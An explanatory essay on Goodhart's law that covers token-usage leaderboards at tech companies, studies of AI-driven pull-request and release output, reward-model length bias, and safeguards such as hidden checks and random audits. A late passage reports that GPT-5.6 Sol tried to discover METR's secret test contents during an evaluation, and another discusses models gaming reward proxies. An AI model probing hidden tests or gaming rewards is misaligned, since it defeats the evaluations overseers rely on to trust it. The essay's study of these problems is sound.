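Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. A software company could create the same problem by paying for each pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review. An engineer could split one change into five pull requests and be paid five times.

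A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. A longer benchmark reduces random error, for example, but doesn't stop an engineer from splitting changes.

### Poor from the start, or spoiled by the reward

A measure that fails after a company starts to reward it may have been poor all along. Suppose a team fixed about 80 bugs per 100 pull requests every month for a year. The company then introduces a bonus for pull requests, and the team submits 200 a month that fix 90 bugs, or 45 per 100. If a similar team without the bonus still fixes about 80 per 100, the bonus probably made a sound measure unreliable. If the other team's rate fell too, the bugs may have become harder to fix.

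If the first team's count had already swung between 30 and 90 before the bonus, it was never a good measure of bugs fixed, and removing the bonus would not make it one. Token counts have the same weakness as a measure of useful work. The small Qwen model on OckBench wrote far more than the large one and did worse, although nobody was rewarding it for length. Token counts can still be a reasonable sign of something else, such as whether employees have started to use AI.

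### Ranking staff by the tokens they use

In 2026, several technology companies ranked employees by how many AI tokens they used, which became known as tokenmaxxing. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down* says the leaderboard tracked the top 250 users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* cites a report by The Information that Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

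The leaderboard counted input tokens as well as output tokens. This favours long, repetitive runs, because an agent processes its earlier results again at every step.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*, relays a Financial Times report that employees gave AI useless tasks to improve their rankings. The article names Meta and Amazon as companies with such incentives, and quotes Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." It doesn't estimate how many tokens were used on these tasks, so the reports establish that gaming happened but not how common it was.

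The companies soon drew back:

- **Meta** closed its leaderboard. In a notice quoted by People Matters, the company said it did so because someone had shared the data outside the company. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to worries about rewarding consumption. Both may be true.
- **Amazon** retired its dashboard, KiroRank, according to LeadDev.
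- **Microsoft** executive Jay Parikh told staff in an email that the company was not optimising for token use and that divisions would get targets and might face restrictions. LeadDev takes this from 404 Media, which saw the email.
- **Uber** spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and in June capped each employee's spending on tokens at $1,500 a month, Rogelberg reports.
- **Shopify** replaced its leaderboard with a usage dashboard and added automatic limits to catch runaway agents, according to Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*.

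Conaway, writing for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, rejects leaderboards but sees two possible benefits. About 30% of developers in a DORA survey trusted AI output little or not at all, and a ranking may persuade some of them to try the tools. It can also identify heavy users who could teach their colleagues. Angie Jones, a former vice-president at the payments company Block, says in LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) that tracking tokens helped early in adoption. She dropped the measure once adoption was clear because it did not measure productivity.

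Conaway objects mainly that people can raise a token count very easily. Rewarding token use can also cause less obvious problems. Some developers reportedly kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, and people under pressure to produce more may accept poor code without careful review. Much of this evidence comes from press reports and anecdotes. Conaway considers individual scores harmful and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case instead.

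Salesforce, a business software company, proposes replacing token counts with agentic work units, which are meant to count the work that agents complete. The company told Axios that it had generated 2.4 billion units, and that Singapore Airlines uses them to track how long agents take to resolve customers' problems. But Axios warns that the units may be another vanity metric, because Salesforce designs the formula, decides what counts as a unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. The formula also produces a different output for each customer, so the 2.4 billion total combines units that aren't comparable. An airline could test its own figure by checking a random sample of units to see how many passengers had their problem solved.

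### More pull requests at one company

Pull requests are closer to useful work than tokens, since each one contains a proposed change to the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the company's code within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

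| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with further use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and two other methods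 gave smaller estimates.

The researchers looked for signs that developers were gaming the target. Splitting changes would have made pull requests smaller, but the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose as individual developers took up AI, which is also evidence against gaming. This timing gives some support to the argument that companies should encourage people to practise with the tools.

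Even without gaming, the target hid rising costs and a decline in human review. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7, so the tool's cost per pull request grew about twelvefold. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while a smaller share got a human review, so the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

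He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when the review process has changed. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but the number per developer rose by about 40%. These figures make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but they don't measure whether the code was useful. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for other companies.

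The decline in human review may not be typical either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of 224 organisations, found that humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few people who submit many pull requests account for much of it.

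### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effects of AI further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for others to use.

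| Measure | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a 180% gain, while one who counted releases would report 30%. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Demirer and colleagues explain it by human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With a single stage and equal weights for code and human work, this elasticity gives:

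output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and no amount of code can raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more work. The full model has several stages, and the same limit applies at each.

Released software is useful only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose on most of the marketplaces from mid-2025, but the apps' total use in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

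The study by He and colleagues shows that the same developers submitted more changes after they started using AI, but it has no data on whether customers benefited. Demirer and colleagues measure how much smaller AI's effect is on releases than on code. Their marketplace data come closest to measuring useful work, but they cover all new apps, whoever made them, and use ratings and downloads as proxies. The data also omit software that companies build for their own use, which might be valuable.

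### How training can favour longer answers

Developers reward models for proxies too, often when they train a model on human preferences:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices.
3. The developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model's score is a proxy for what people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which the proxy fails. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. This is causal Goodhart, because the earlier answers were good for the information they contained, and the extra words add none.

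Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would match their choices 70% of the time, regardless of what the answers contained. A language model trained with this reward model could then raise its score by repeating itself.

A language model that judges answers in an evaluation can have the same bias. In the next example, the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus 1 point for every 100 words.

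| Answer | True quality | Words | Judge's score | Score minus 1 point per 100 words | Score minus 2 points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 200 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 400 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 500 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

The judge wrongly puts B ahead of A. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words removes the bias, but subtracting 2 puts A ahead of C, the best answer. To estimate the right correction, a developer can lengthen some answers without adding information and measure how much the judge's score rises. The correction may still be wrong for other kinds of question. The developer can also train the reward model on more pairs of similar length, or pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, but someone has to collect those comparisons.

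A penalty that is too strong can also lead a model to do less than the task requires, much as one training method produced a model that hardly ever called its tools.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argues that its models were unlikely to manipulate a proxy deliberately because they were not capable enough, but warns that later models might be capable of it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find out what METR's secret tests contained, which suggests that some models now are. METR observed these attempts in an evaluation rather than in training, but training that rewarded them could make them more common.

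### Safeguards and what they cost

A second measure can make a proxy harder to game. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends using a slate of metrics to get a fuller picture. For software, the engineering specialist Ankit Jain, quoted in LeadDev, would pair every activity measure with a quality measure, such as how often changes cause failures or how much work they create for reviewers.

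The second measure has to detect the likely failure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pairing the number of pull requests with the share that developers reverted would have shown nothing wrong while human review declined. A target for the share that people reviewed would have revealed the decline, but reviewers could meet it by approving changes without reading them. About half of the company's pull requests were already approved without a comment. Each extra measure also takes time to collect, and managers have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

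Hidden checks make gaming harder because people don't know exactly what to aim for. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests keeping some measures secret, selecting them at random or choosing them after the work is done. But people may think it unfair to be judged by rules they can't see, and the law sometimes requires openness. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn what the organisation wants. A company could publish the goal, such as code that works and is easy to maintain, and keep only the choice of checks secret. Model developers can keep some tests out of training, but the tests become a little less independent each time developers use the results to choose between versions.

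Random audits can cover work that is too extensive to check in full. If a company audits 5% of pull requests and an engineer submits 20 worthless ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, provided the auditor recognises it. For 500 developers who each submit 44 pull requests a month, 1,100 audits at half an hour each would take 550 hours a month, the full-time work of three or four people. If the auditors change what they look for from month to month, developers can't prepare for the audits as easily, but the results are harder to compare over time.

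The simplest safeguard is to keep figures that help diagnose problems out of pay and performance reviews. An engineer has little reason to inflate a token count that only helps the company find runaway agents. But this may not be enough if colleagues can see who is ahead. Meta described its leaderboard as a fun way to look at tokens, and Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent* reports that some employees left agents running idle for hours to climb it. Reporting totals by team would remove much of that temptation but make it harder for the company to identify skilled users who could teach everyone else.
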